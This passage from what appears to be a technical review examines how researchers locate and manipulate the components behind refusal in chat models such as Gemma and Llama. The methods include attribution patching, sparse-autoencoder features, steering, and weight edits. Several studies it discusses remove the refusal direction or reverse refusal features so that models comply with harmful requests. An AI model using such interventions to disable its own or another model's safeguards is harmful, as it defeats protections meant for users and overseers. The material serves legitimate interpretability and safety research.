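| --- | --- | --- |
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes to values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
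| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

This experiment resolves much of the concern about the softmax because it uses no gradients and freezes all heads together, so neither a flat slope nor a backup head could hide a large effect. Changes in attention weights evidently matter much less to steering than changes in values do.

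The weights still contribute to steering, since freezing them lowered its success rate on harmful prompts in Llama 3.2 3B by almost a fifth, from 85% to 70%. Counting replies could also miss smaller changes that don't affect whether the model refuses.

Steering can also influence the frozen attention weights indirectly, because they are computed on text that the model has already written under steering. Once a reply begins "I cannot", even the unsteered model is processing a refusal, and its heads may attend accordingly. The weights are free of this influence only at the first token of the reply, so a separate result for that token would be a cleaner test.

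Even a perfect result would show only that steering doesn't need to change the attention weights. Each head still needs those weights to select what it copies, and the experiment takes them from the unsteered run, so they could still be essential to refusal.

#### What the heads write

A head multiplies the added vector by the same value and output matrices on every prompt, so its direct response to steering is fixed except for its scale. The researchers could therefore calculate this response without running the model. They compared the heads' responses with the directions that promote each word in the vocabulary.

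For one head in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, the closest words included "prohibition" and "forbidding", and similar words appeared for all three vectors. A head in layer 17 had a strongly negative attribution score, and reversing its response produced words related to harm. This head apparently removes some of what the others add. The researchers hand-picked the displayed words from each head's top 20, so these interpretations are suggestive at best.

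### From steering back to ordinary refusal

The circuit that carries an added vector may differ from the one that produces an ordinary refusal. Activations in the layers before the vector is added are identical in both runs, so every edge there scores zero, and the researchers left those edges out. These layers may contain the components that recognise a harmful request and begin to write the refusal direction, and steering bypasses those components.

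An added vector also arrives all at once and at every position, while the model's own refusal signal builds up over several layers. Later components may therefore respond differently to the two, and the vector may cause refusals through connections that the model rarely uses for refusal.

The experiment is closer to ordinary refusal on harmful prompts, where the unsteered model refuses normally and steering subtracts the refusal direction. Some of the edges that carry this subtraction probably also carry the model's own refusal signal. Patching the circuit's edges with activity from a harmless prompt, without adding any vector, would test this. If ordinary refusals stopped, the steering circuit and the ordinary refusal circuit would at least overlap. Cheng and colleagues did not report this test.

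They also leave the role of MLP blocks largely unexplored, although these blocks receive 50% to 56% of the strongest edges. Given this and the results of Nguyen and colleagues, MLP blocks are an obvious thing to study next.

### Using attribution to choose which weights to edit

If gradient attribution finds the parts that matter for refusal, changing those parts should work better than changing others. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this by making six Llama and Gemma chat models refuse more requests in one of five categories, such as crime or hate.

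The first step was to score the output channels of MLP blocks using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The two runs being compared share the same harmful request, followed in one by a refusing phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" and in the other by a complying phrase such as "Sure, here is". The metric is the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token distributions at the last input token. Integrated gradients avoid the zero scores that KL divergence produces with plain attribution patching.

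The researchers measure at the last input token, which comes after the added phrase, so the model has already processed a refusal or an agreement. The scores therefore show which channels help it continue each kind of reply, and these may differ from the channels that cause it to start refusing.

Kasliwal and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring 15% or 20% of channels, which contain less than 5% of the model's weights. They trained one copy of the model on refusals and another on compliant openings, updating only these channels' weights. To produce the edited model, they added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model.

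One control made the same kind of edit to the MLP output weights without selecting channels, and another used the lowest-scoring channels. The table shows refusal rates for two models, averaged over the five categories.

| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
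| No selection | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
| Lowest-scoring | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| Highest-scoring | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the highest-scoring channels raised refusal of harmful requests about 20 points more than editing the lowest-scoring ones, so the scores are informative for this model. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap was only about 4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the highest-scoring channels, because the researchers tuned the edit strength for them and reused it for the others.

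Selection has a smaller advantage over no selection than the paper suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests were equally common on average with and without selection, while selection reduced refusals of harmless ones from 8.3% to 5.6%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the crime category, where the rate fell from 15.4% to 2.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, selection raised refusals of harmful requests by 3 points and left refusals of harmless ones about the same. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

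In Llama-3.1-8B, the channels were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, with few in between. This is surprising because work on the refusal direction and on transplanted weights points to the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that early layers form the relevant representations and the last layer determines the output. The added phrases could also explain the pattern, since early layers process the words of each phrase and the last layer predicts the word that follows it.

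The same doubt applies to their finding that different categories of harm share a circuit. For any two categories, about 57% of the channels selected for either were selected for both, compared with about 11% by chance. But every category used the same sets of refusing and complying phrases, so the shared channels might be the ones that process these phrases. Repeating the scoring with harmless requests followed by the same phrases would help settle this. The researchers caution that the scores don't give a complete causal account and that redundant pathways may remain.

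### Ranking heads by whole replies

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) again use pairs of prompts in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, but score heads by their effect on whole replies. For refusal, they wrote 50 pairs of requests that differ in one token, where the model answers one and refuses the other. They recorded replies of about 128 tokens to each request.

Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), patches a head with its activation from the other prompt and measures how this changes the log probability of the replies. The log probability of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens:

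log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

A head receives a high score if patching it makes the reply to the refused request more likely after the answered request. One version of GCM measures these effects with exact patches, and another estimates them with attribution patching.

Using the whole reply avoids having to pick one refusing and one complying token, but it may help less with refusals than with other behaviours. Once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but I", the next words are often nearly certain. The log probability of a nearly certain token has almost no gradient, so the first few words could still supply most of the score.

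The researchers compared these rankings with three alternatives. One disables heads instead of patching them, one uses linear probes on a head's output to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and one picks heads at random. They steered the chosen heads and used another language model to judge the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was fluent and relevant to the request. In one successful case, the steered model refused to write a speech promoting peace.

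The table gives success rates averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The first column covers refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The second covers inducing refusal in one of these models, SOLAR-10.7B, by adding the difference between average activations.

| Ranking of heads | All tasks and models | Refusal in SOLAR-10.7B |
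| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Disabling heads | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Attribution patching did as well as exact patching overall and almost as well on refusal in SOLAR-10.7B. The linear probes were hardly better than chance on that task, possibly because many heads distinguish harmful from harmless requests without affecting the reply.

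Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that both patching methods beat probes and random selection with p-values below 0.001. Their test treats 3,240 combinations of settings as separate comparisons, although many reuse the same ranking and prompts, so the reported p-values are too small. Good rankings helped less when the researchers trained the steering intervention on example replies than when they computed it from average activations.

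The success rates could be equal even if the gradient estimates differed from the exact effects. When the researchers induced refusal in Qwen1.5-14B by adding the difference between average activations, the best result from a small selection of heads used 144 of 1,600 (9%). Two lists of this length can differ in many places and still contain enough useful heads. The researchers also multiplied the difference by up to ten, which could compensate for a mediocre choice of heads.

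In some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few. In those cases, successful steering is poor evidence that refusal, or any other behaviour, depends mainly on the highest-ranked heads.

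## Sparse-autoencoder features behind refusal

An attention head or MLP block can do several unrelated jobs, so knowing that it affects refusal doesn't show what information it passes on. Sparse autoencoders split activations into smaller units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as weapons or fraud. A single layer has tens of thousands of these units, so a gradient estimate is a practical way to search them.

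### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from a language model. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation. Each direction is called a feature, and the number that goes with it is the feature's strength:

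activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, *vᵢ* is its direction and *b* is a constant. The last term, *ε*, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not capture. The autoencoder is trained to keep this error small while using few features at a time.

There are many more features than dimensions in the activation, because a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them are present at once. Researchers usually name a feature by having another language model summarise the passages that activate it most strongly.

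Attribution patching can treat each feature as a component. The score is the change in the feature's strength between two runs, multiplied by the slope of the measure along the feature's direction:

score = (change in fᵢ) × (vᵢ · ∇m)

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers and is (4.5, 3) on a harmful prompt. A weapons feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and a refusal feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 4. They add up to (4.4, 3.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.2). On the matching harmless prompt, the strengths are 1 and 0 and the error is (0.3, 0.1). If the gradient of the logit difference is (1, 2), the scores are:

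| Part of the activation | Change | Slope | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons feature | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Refusal feature | −4 | 2.2 | −8.8 |
| Reconstruction error | (0.2, 0.3) | (1, 2) | +0.8 |

The scores add up to −9, the score of the whole activation. The error contributes to this total but isn't a named feature, so a list of features is an incomplete explanation when the error's score is large. In experiments that edit features, passing only the edited reconstruction to the next layer also deletes the error, and that alone may change the reply. Removing randomly chosen features in the same way is a useful control.

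### Features that feed the refusal direction

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early features that influence the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured the component of the layer 15 activation along that direction at the prompt's last token, then computed its gradient with respect to the layer 5 activations. For each feature, they took the gradient's dot product with the feature's direction at each token and summed the results over the prompt.

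They wrote three requests that the model answers but that they expected it to come close to refusing. The requests were for a strategy for hugging a person, help testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. For the hugging request, high-scoring features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the features with the most negative scores concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures. The laboratory request produced features for death and infectious disease, and the payment request produced features for scams and concealment.

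Adding one of these features to the prompt's activations made the model refuse and give a reason that matched the feature. For example, when the scam feature was added to the payment request, the model declined to explain how to scam people. A reader of the post objected that models seem to decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards, so the stated reason is weak evidence about the cause. The effect on the refusal component is better evidence. High-scoring features for the hugging request raised it substantially, while randomly chosen features had a smaller effect.

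The score uses only the slope, not the change in the feature's strength, so a feature can score highly even when it is inactive on the prompt. The method is good at finding concepts that would cause a refusal if present, but it doesn't show which features cause actual refusals.

Lee, Breck and Arditi suspected that the measure would be saturated and the gradient uninformative on requests that the model already refuses, so they avoided such requests. They did not test this suspicion. Their measure involves no output probabilities, so the saturation would have to arise between layers 5 and 15. They describe their choice of layer 5 as arbitrary. Three handwritten prompts are too few to show how often the method works.

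### Searching for refusal features with attribution

A fuller search comes from Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using publicly available autoencoders for the residual stream. Their measure is a difference between the probabilities of two first tokens:

m = P(complying token) − P(refusing token)

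The refusing token is "I", as in "I cannot help". The complying token is the first token the model writes when the researchers remove the refusal direction. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to limit saturation.

Attribution patching normally needs a second prompt of about the same length, which is hard to find for most real requests. Yeo and colleagues instead ran the same harmful prompt again with the refusal direction removed, and used the activations from this steered run as the replacements. The search then had three steps:

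1. In each layer, keep the ten features whose directions are most similar to the refusal direction.
2. Score these features by attribution, averaging over the prompt's tokens.
3. Keep the 20 features with the highest scores across all layers.

This gives a separate set of features for each request. Averaging the scores over many requests gives one set for a whole dataset.

The researchers tested the features by reversing their strengths on 300 harmful requests from three benchmarks and using a classifier to check whether the model complied. They compared their method with ranking features by attribution alone, by similarity to the refusal direction alone, and by the difference in strength between harmful and harmless prompts.

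Attribution alone did poorly, and in Gemma its top features were often about topics like creativity or programming syntax. Shortlisting the features first gave sets with a much clearer effect on refusal. Similarity alone also worked in Llama but not in Gemma, possibly because it favoured features from the layer where the researchers had computed the direction.

The interventions also affected ordinary abilities. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics and science questions.

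| Intervention in Gemma 2 2B | Mathematics | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.2% | 73.7% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| Features chosen by difference in strength | 23.2% | 63.1% |
| Features chosen by similarity | 57.6% | 72.1% |
| Features chosen by attribution alone | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| Features chosen by shortlist and attribution | 60.1% | 72.9% |

Choosing features by their difference in strength did serious damage, which shows that a feature can respond to harmful prompts and still be needed for other tasks. The shortlist did no better than attribution alone on these questions, so its advantage was a stronger effect on refusal.

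#### Why attribution chose irrelevant features

Yeo and colleagues blame the measure, since a refusal is a whole reply and the search measures only the effect on its first token. A feature can score highly by making "I" less likely for reasons unrelated to harm. Tan had also found this problem in another Gemma model.

The complying token may add to the problem. In the study by Lee, Breck and Arditi, Gemma's reply to the hugging request began with the symbols that mark a heading. If the search compares "I" with a formatting symbol, a feature for programming syntax could easily affect the result. Yeo and colleagues did not test this, but comparing several refusing tokens with several complying ones would be a simple check.

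They also suggest that attribution worked better in Llama because its autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, while Gemma's keeps every feature above a threshold. The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal direction of a small chat model consists of several features associated with the wording of refusals. Only one of them writes the opening token, and that feature carries the causal effect. A first-token measure would be well suited to finding it, but less suited to finding features that determine whether the model refuses or that keep a refusal going after its first word. Yeo and colleagues used replies of up to 256 tokens in their final test, so the first-token measure could cause their search to miss features, but it could not make useless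 features look effective.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues next asked whether the models represent harm and refusal separately. They took seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, such as fraud and physical harm, and found a set of features for each. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every set. They called these refusal features and the remaining, more category-specific ones harm features.

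Changing the refusal features weakened refusal more than changing the harm features did, even in the category the harm features came from. In Llama, changing the harm features alone had little effect on the replies.

To find out whether harm features drive refusal features, the researchers reversed the strengths of the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. They report a suppression rate:

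suppression = (strength before − strength after) / strength before

As a control, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features. The larger number matters because most features have an activation of zero on any one prompt, so changing their sign has no effect.

| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in P("I"), harm features | Fall in P("I"), random features |
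| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the strength of the refusal features in both models. This supports the idea that the model first recognises a kind of harm and then activates a more general refusal signal. The refusal features were strongest on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, much like the signal that Arditi and Obeso found at a bracket in Llama-2-7b-chat.

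Part of the effect could have a simpler explanation, because all of these features came from a shortlist of features similar to the refusal direction (average cosine similarity was 0.19 for harm features and 0.23 for refusal features). Reversing a harm feature therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction, which could weaken the refusal features even if the model never uses the harm feature itself. Random features don't control for this because they are unlikely to point the same way. A better control would be unrelated features with the same similarity to the refusal direction.

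The labels are also uncertain, because a feature that detects harm in general would appear in all seven sets and so count as a refusal feature. One of Llama's refusal features has the automatic description "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", which sounds more like harm than refusal. Another appears to be about advertising.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the refusal features track refusal. It compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with plainly harmful versions that the model refused. When the model answered the reworded request, its refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When it refused both versions, the differences were only 18% and 10%. Llama's harm features changed little in either case (10% and 5%), so Llama apparently still represented the harm when its refusal features weakened. Gemma's harm features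 also weakened, by 49% when the model complied.

The researchers also trained classifiers to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on reworded harmful requests that the model had answered. A classifier that used only the refusal features labelled 85% of these requests harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama. A classifier that used the whole activation labelled 52% harmless in Gemma and 3% in Llama. The refusal features evidently reflected the model's behaviour more than the topic of the request.

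### Judging incoherent replies

Changing many features at once can damage a model's language, which makes the results hard to score. Yeo and colleagues found that searching replies for stock phrases recognises refusals fairly well but can't confirm that the model complied. For example, one damaged model repeated the word "the" over and over, and another answered a request for advice on an illegal business with general advice on starting a company.

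They also found that Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, misjudged incoherent replies, but they describe the error inconsistently. In the main text they write that Llama Guard often gave such replies low risk scores, while in the appendix they report that it often flagged nonsense as unsafe. They settled on the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, which checks whether a reply does what the request asked for.

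Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, show that Llama Guard can greatly overcount harmful replies by flagging incoherent text. In Gemma 2 9B, a person read 30 incoherent replies that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe after a very large number of features had been removed, and judged all 30 to be gibberish. Filtering out such text with simple checks for repetition and odd characters doesn't solve the problem. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Llama Guard counted 47.7% of replies as harmful after this filter, while the HarmBench classifier counted 0.8% of the same replies.

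This is less of a worry for the study by Yeo and colleagues, because they used the stricter classifier and changed only 20 features. In the published version, they also varied the strength of the change in Gemma. As the strength increased, the rate of harmful replies rose from 29% to 75%, then fell to 70% at the strongest setting. Accuracy on science questions fell from 73% to 69% over the same range, so the strongest changes were probably starting to damage the model.

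### A search that starts from the refusal direction

Yeo and colleagues use the refusal direction twice in their search. They use it to shortlist features, so a feature at right angles to the direction is unlikely to become a candidate, however much that feature affects refusal. They also use it to produce the replacement activations, by removing the direction from the model's activations. This changes an activation only along that direction, apart from knock-on effects in later layers. An early feature that detects a harmful topic without depending on the direction therefore has almost the same strength with and without the removal, so its attribution score is close to zero.

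The comparison with attribution alone has the same limitation, because it used the same steered activations. Only the ranking by difference in strength did not use the direction. The results therefore show that a small set of features can reproduce much of the direction's effect, but they can't show whether the model has other ways to refuse. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the shortlist depends on the quality of the direction, and that keeping so few features may leave out relevant ones.

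*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a follow-up on the same two models, also starts by collecting features near a refusal direction. Lee, Breck and Arditi's method uses the direction only as its measure, so it can also find features that don't resemble the direction.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) argues that existing methods miss safety features that a disguised request has suppressed, because they select features that are active on the prompt. It proposes a score that also considers how strongly other activity suppresses a feature.

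#### Autoencoders trained on the base model

Yeo and colleagues experimented on chat models but used public autoencoders trained on the base models. If safety training added something new to the activations, these autoencoders may have no feature for it.

The researchers checked this in Gemma by training the autoencoders for layers 12 to 16 further on chat conversations. The autoencoders performed about equally well before and after this training on the usual test, which measures how well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations. But they reconstructed the refusal direction better after it, with the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original rising from 0.86 to 0.98. Squaring these figures gives the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction accounts for, which rose from about 74% to 96%.

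About a quarter of the direction was therefore in the reconstruction error, so attribution to features missed it. Safety training may have added some of this missing part, although the chat conversations also differ from ordinary text in format and style. The researchers did not repeat their search with the retrained autoencoders, so we don't know whether the list of refusal features would change.

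### More than one kind of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests, for example because the request is incomplete or the model cannot process audio. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They studied chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

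In Gemma 2 9B, related categories had similar directions. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.06. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain such differences.

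Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of all requests, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control over whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses. For example, Gemma tended to explain that it is an AI when given the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, while the directions for harmful requests produced warnings about crime and ethics.

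The directions look more alike at high strength than at lower strength because refusal rates cannot rise above 100%. At a weaker setting, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Directions derived from harmful requests generally had larger effects.

Removing a direction separated the two kinds of refusal more clearly. The researchers tested requests that Gemma had always refused, and removed one direction derived from harmful requests. Gemma then refused 0% to 15% of the harmful requests, depending on the category, but still refused 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or similar. The direction evidently contributes to both kinds of refusal, but the second kind also has other causes.

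Results like these depend heavily on the prompts used to compute the direction. In another test on Gemma, removing a direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts ended 76% of refusals, but removing one computed from a different selection of the same size from the same dataset ended only 2%. A feature search that starts from a refusal direction would also be sensitive to the choice of prompts.

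#### Shared and separate features

Joad and colleagues used autoencoders to explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. This ranking measures association and uses no gradients. In each of three Gemma layers, all 11 categories shared about 880 of their 1,000 highest-ranked features. The researchers interpret these as a shared core of refusal features, with a smaller number specific to a category or style.

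The size of this core is doubtful. An autoencoder of this type at layer 20 has only about 90 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones. If many features have tied scores near zero, the same ones could fill the bottom of every list. Most of the categories also share a pool of harmless prompts, which makes the lists more alike.

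Much smaller feature sets provide stronger evidence for a shared component. Adding the average direction of ten top features from one category also raised refusals across all categories, while random features had much weaker effects.

The labels of shared features can be misleading. When a language model labelled one feature from a mixture of examples, it chose a label about harmful public communications. From examples of requests beyond the model's abilities, it labelled the same feature as a request for an unsupported type of media. The feature may represent something common to both, or it may be active for several unrelated reasons.

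Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether different kinds of refusal depend on different features. They compared harmful requests with requests about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", in Gemma 2 9B. For each kind of request, they selected 250 features at layer 20 that were more active on those requests than on ordinary questions, then set them to zero.

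| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of requests about the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Selected on harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Selected on requests about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features made no difference, so the reconstruction error is unlikely to explain the results. The autoencoder also came from the chat model, which avoids the mismatch in the study by Yeo and colleagues.

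The drop from 100% to 35% overstates the effect on what the model disclosed. According to a language model that judged the replies, removing these features reduced formal refusals of requests about the tested model from 65% to 40% but raised evasive answers from 35% to 50%. After the removal, only 10% of replies were neither. Removing the features therefore changed the wording of many refusals without making the model answer.

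Khindkar and Povarova also repeated the experiment at layers 9 and 31 and argue that the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits. At layer 9, removing the features for harmful requests had almost no effect. At layer 31, removing them also weakened refusals of requests about the model. This overlap fits two detectors that share a final stage for producing refusals better than it fits separate circuits, but at most 20 test prompts of each kind are too few to settle the question.

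Neither study used attribution to choose its features, so it is unclear which of them an attribution search would find. A search based on harmful requests would probably miss many of the features behind refusals about the model itself. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction that separates requests about the model from ordinary questions has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the usual refusal direction.

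## Comparing base models with safety-trained models

To find out what safety training changed, researchers compare a safety-trained model with the base model it was trained from, which has the same architecture. Studying the chat model alone can show which components contribute to refusal, but not what they did before safety training. An attention head that contributes to refusal may have had the same role in the base model, a different role, or no notable role.

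### Ranking components in each model

The simplest design runs attribution patching separately in each model, on the same pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. With B for the base model and C for the chat model, a component's two scores are:

score in B = ∇m_B · (harmless activation in B − harmful activation in B)

score in C = ∇m_C · (harmless activation in C − harmful activation in C)

A component that ranks low in B and high in C is a candidate for something that safety training changed.

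This comparison assumes that the prompts and the measure mean the same thing in both models, and that components keep their roles. If training moves a function from one head to its neighbour, the first head falls in the rankings and the second rises, although the computation is the same. A head's score can also rise because its own weights changed, because an earlier component now sends it a stronger signal, or because later components respond more to its output.

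### Moving activations from one model to the other

Cross-model patching gives both models the same harmful prompt and copies one component's activation from the chat model into the base model:

exact effect = m_B(a_C) − m_B(a_B)

gradient estimate = ∇m_B(a_B) · (a_C − a_B)

Here *a_B* and *a_C* are the component's activations in the base and chat models, and the gradient comes from the base model's run. If copying the chat model's activation into the base model makes it lean towards refusing, that activation is enough to cause the shift. Copying the base model's activation into the chat model tests whether the chat model needs its own activation to refuse.

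Using the same prompt for both models removes accidental differences in topic. However, *a_C* − *a_B* reflects everything that training changed about the component, including changes that affect tone and format. The design also assumes that the base model's later layers can use an activation from a different network.

### Moving weights

A component's activation can differ between the models even if training never touched the component, because its input has changed. To find the source of a difference, researchers can copy the component's weights instead, leaving the prompt and all other weights alone. With θ for the weights, the effect and its first-order estimate are:

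exact effect = m(θ_B with the component's weights from θ_C) − m(θ_B)

gradient estimate = Σ (θ_C − θ_B) × ∂m/∂θ, summed over the component's weights

Suppose an early neuron outputs *w* on a harmful prompt and a later head multiplies this by *v*, so the logit difference is *vw*. In the base model, *w* is 0 and *v* is 3. Safety training raises *w* to 2 without changing *v*, so the logit difference rises from 0 to 6. Copying either component's activation from the safety-trained model into the base model gives the full effect of 6. Copying the neuron's weights instead also gives 6, but copying the head's weights gives 0, because the head only scales and passes on the neuron's output.

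Swapping trained weights into the base model one component at a time misses changes that have an effect only in combination. If the output is the product *wv*, and training raises *w* from 0 to 2 and *v* from 0 to 3, swapping in either one alone leaves the output at 0. The gradient at the base weights is also zero. Integrated gradients along the straight line between the two sets of weights would attribute 3 of the total change of 6 to each component.

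### Why the two models are hard to compare

#### Format and wording

Chat models are trained with a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model may not have been trained on it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when they used Gemma's chat template, so they had to alter the template slightly. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B did not have this problem with Qwen's chat template.

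Small changes in prompt format can greatly change how often a base model refuses. In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout. With an added opening sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. An experimenter who used the opening sentence for only one of the two models being compared could easily mistake its effect for that of safety training.

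Base models also lack the stock phrases of a trained refusal. LLaMA 1 7B often refused in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna, a chat model trained from it, gave long moral explanations. The logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" might therefore be a good measure of refusal in Vicuna but a poor one in LLaMA 1. A component that makes the base model refuse with different wording would then score near zero. If the same component promotes "Sorry" after safety training, it would wrongly appear to be a product of that training.

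One way to fix the format is to give both models a few worked examples in the prompt. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) put four examples labelled true or false before each factual statement they tested. This is harder for refusal, because examples of refusals would themselves encourage the base model to refuse.

#### Directions that no longer match

Two models can represent the same thing along different directions. An activation patched from one into the other may then fail because later layers don't respond to it, even if the component matters in the model it came from.

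Du and colleagues found that whether a patch between the two models works depends on which model it comes from. For factual knowledge, copying activations from the base model into the trained model almost always worked, while copying the other way often failed. By contrast, a refusal direction from the trained model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had little effect in the trained model. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it makes sense to run every cross-model experiment both ways. Using features from an autoencoder trained on the base model to study the trained model creates a similar mismatch.

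#### Different slopes

Take a prompt that the base model refuses with probability 50% and the chat model with probability 99.9%. Suppose that patching a certain head lowers the logit difference by 2 in both models, so the head contributes equally to both. If the measure is the probability of refusing, saturation makes the estimates very different:

| | Base model | Chat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
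| Probability of refusing | 50% | 99.9% |
| Slope, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Gradient estimate | −0.50 | −0.002 |
| Exact change in probability | −0.38 | −0.006 |
| Change in logit difference | −2 | −2 |

The gradient estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 250. Someone who subtracted one attribution map from the other would conclude that safety training had almost disabled the head. Exact patching doesn't remove the problem, because the exact changes in probability still differ by a factor of 60.

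The logit difference removes this distortion, but it can't remove differences in slope inside the network, for instance where safety training has made a head's attention more concentrated. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores also helps on a single prompt, but when scores are averaged over many prompts, different requests may dominate the average in each model.

### One base model, three ways of training it

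Nguyen and colleagues avoid several of these problems by comparing trained models with each other. They apply three kinds of refusal training to each of three base models, producing nine models. All nine can refuse in stock phrases, and the three versions of each architecture start from the same base model.

The training methods used only partly matched data. Imitation training used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, and the reasoning version added reasoning to the safety data. Preference optimisation needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 pairs from the safety dataset. Some of the apparent effect of preference optimisation may come from this different mixture.

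The table gives exact effects for the components the search shortlisted, all in the five layers where patching the residual stream had the largest effect. As before, an effect of 1 is a full move to the harmless value, and a negative effect means the patch strengthens refusal.

| Model | Training | Largest or typical exact effects | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | 0.75 |
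| | Reasoning | MLP 31: +0.90; head 25: −0.20 | 0.81 |
| | Preference | Spread over MLP blocks; head 25: −0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Imitation | All components: +0.24 to +0.47 | 0.45 |
| | Reasoning | MLP 39: −0.44; MLP 37: +0.25; heads: −0.09 to +0.08 | 0.93 |
| | Preference | All components: +0.24 to +0.47 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | Late MLP blocks promote refusal | 0.79 |
| | Reasoning | MLP 31: −0.36 | 0.90 |
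| | Preference | MLP 32: +0.48; strongest head: +0.19 | 0.87 |

The last column comes from a bootstrap. The researchers drew 1,000 new samples from their prompt pairs, reranked the components for each sample, and correlated each new ranking with the original. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed.

In Llama, one attention head worked against refusal under all three training methods, though less so when training included reasoning or preferences. Because the head had this role in all three cases, the role may well have been present in the base model. This remains a guess, since the researchers report component effects only for the trained models. The obvious next step would be to run attribution on the base model.

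Reasoning had the most consistent influence on the refusal direction. In all three architectures, the direction of the model trained with reasoning differed more from those of the other two models than those two differed from each other. All the trained models' directions also differed from the base model's.

#### Why the signs disagreed

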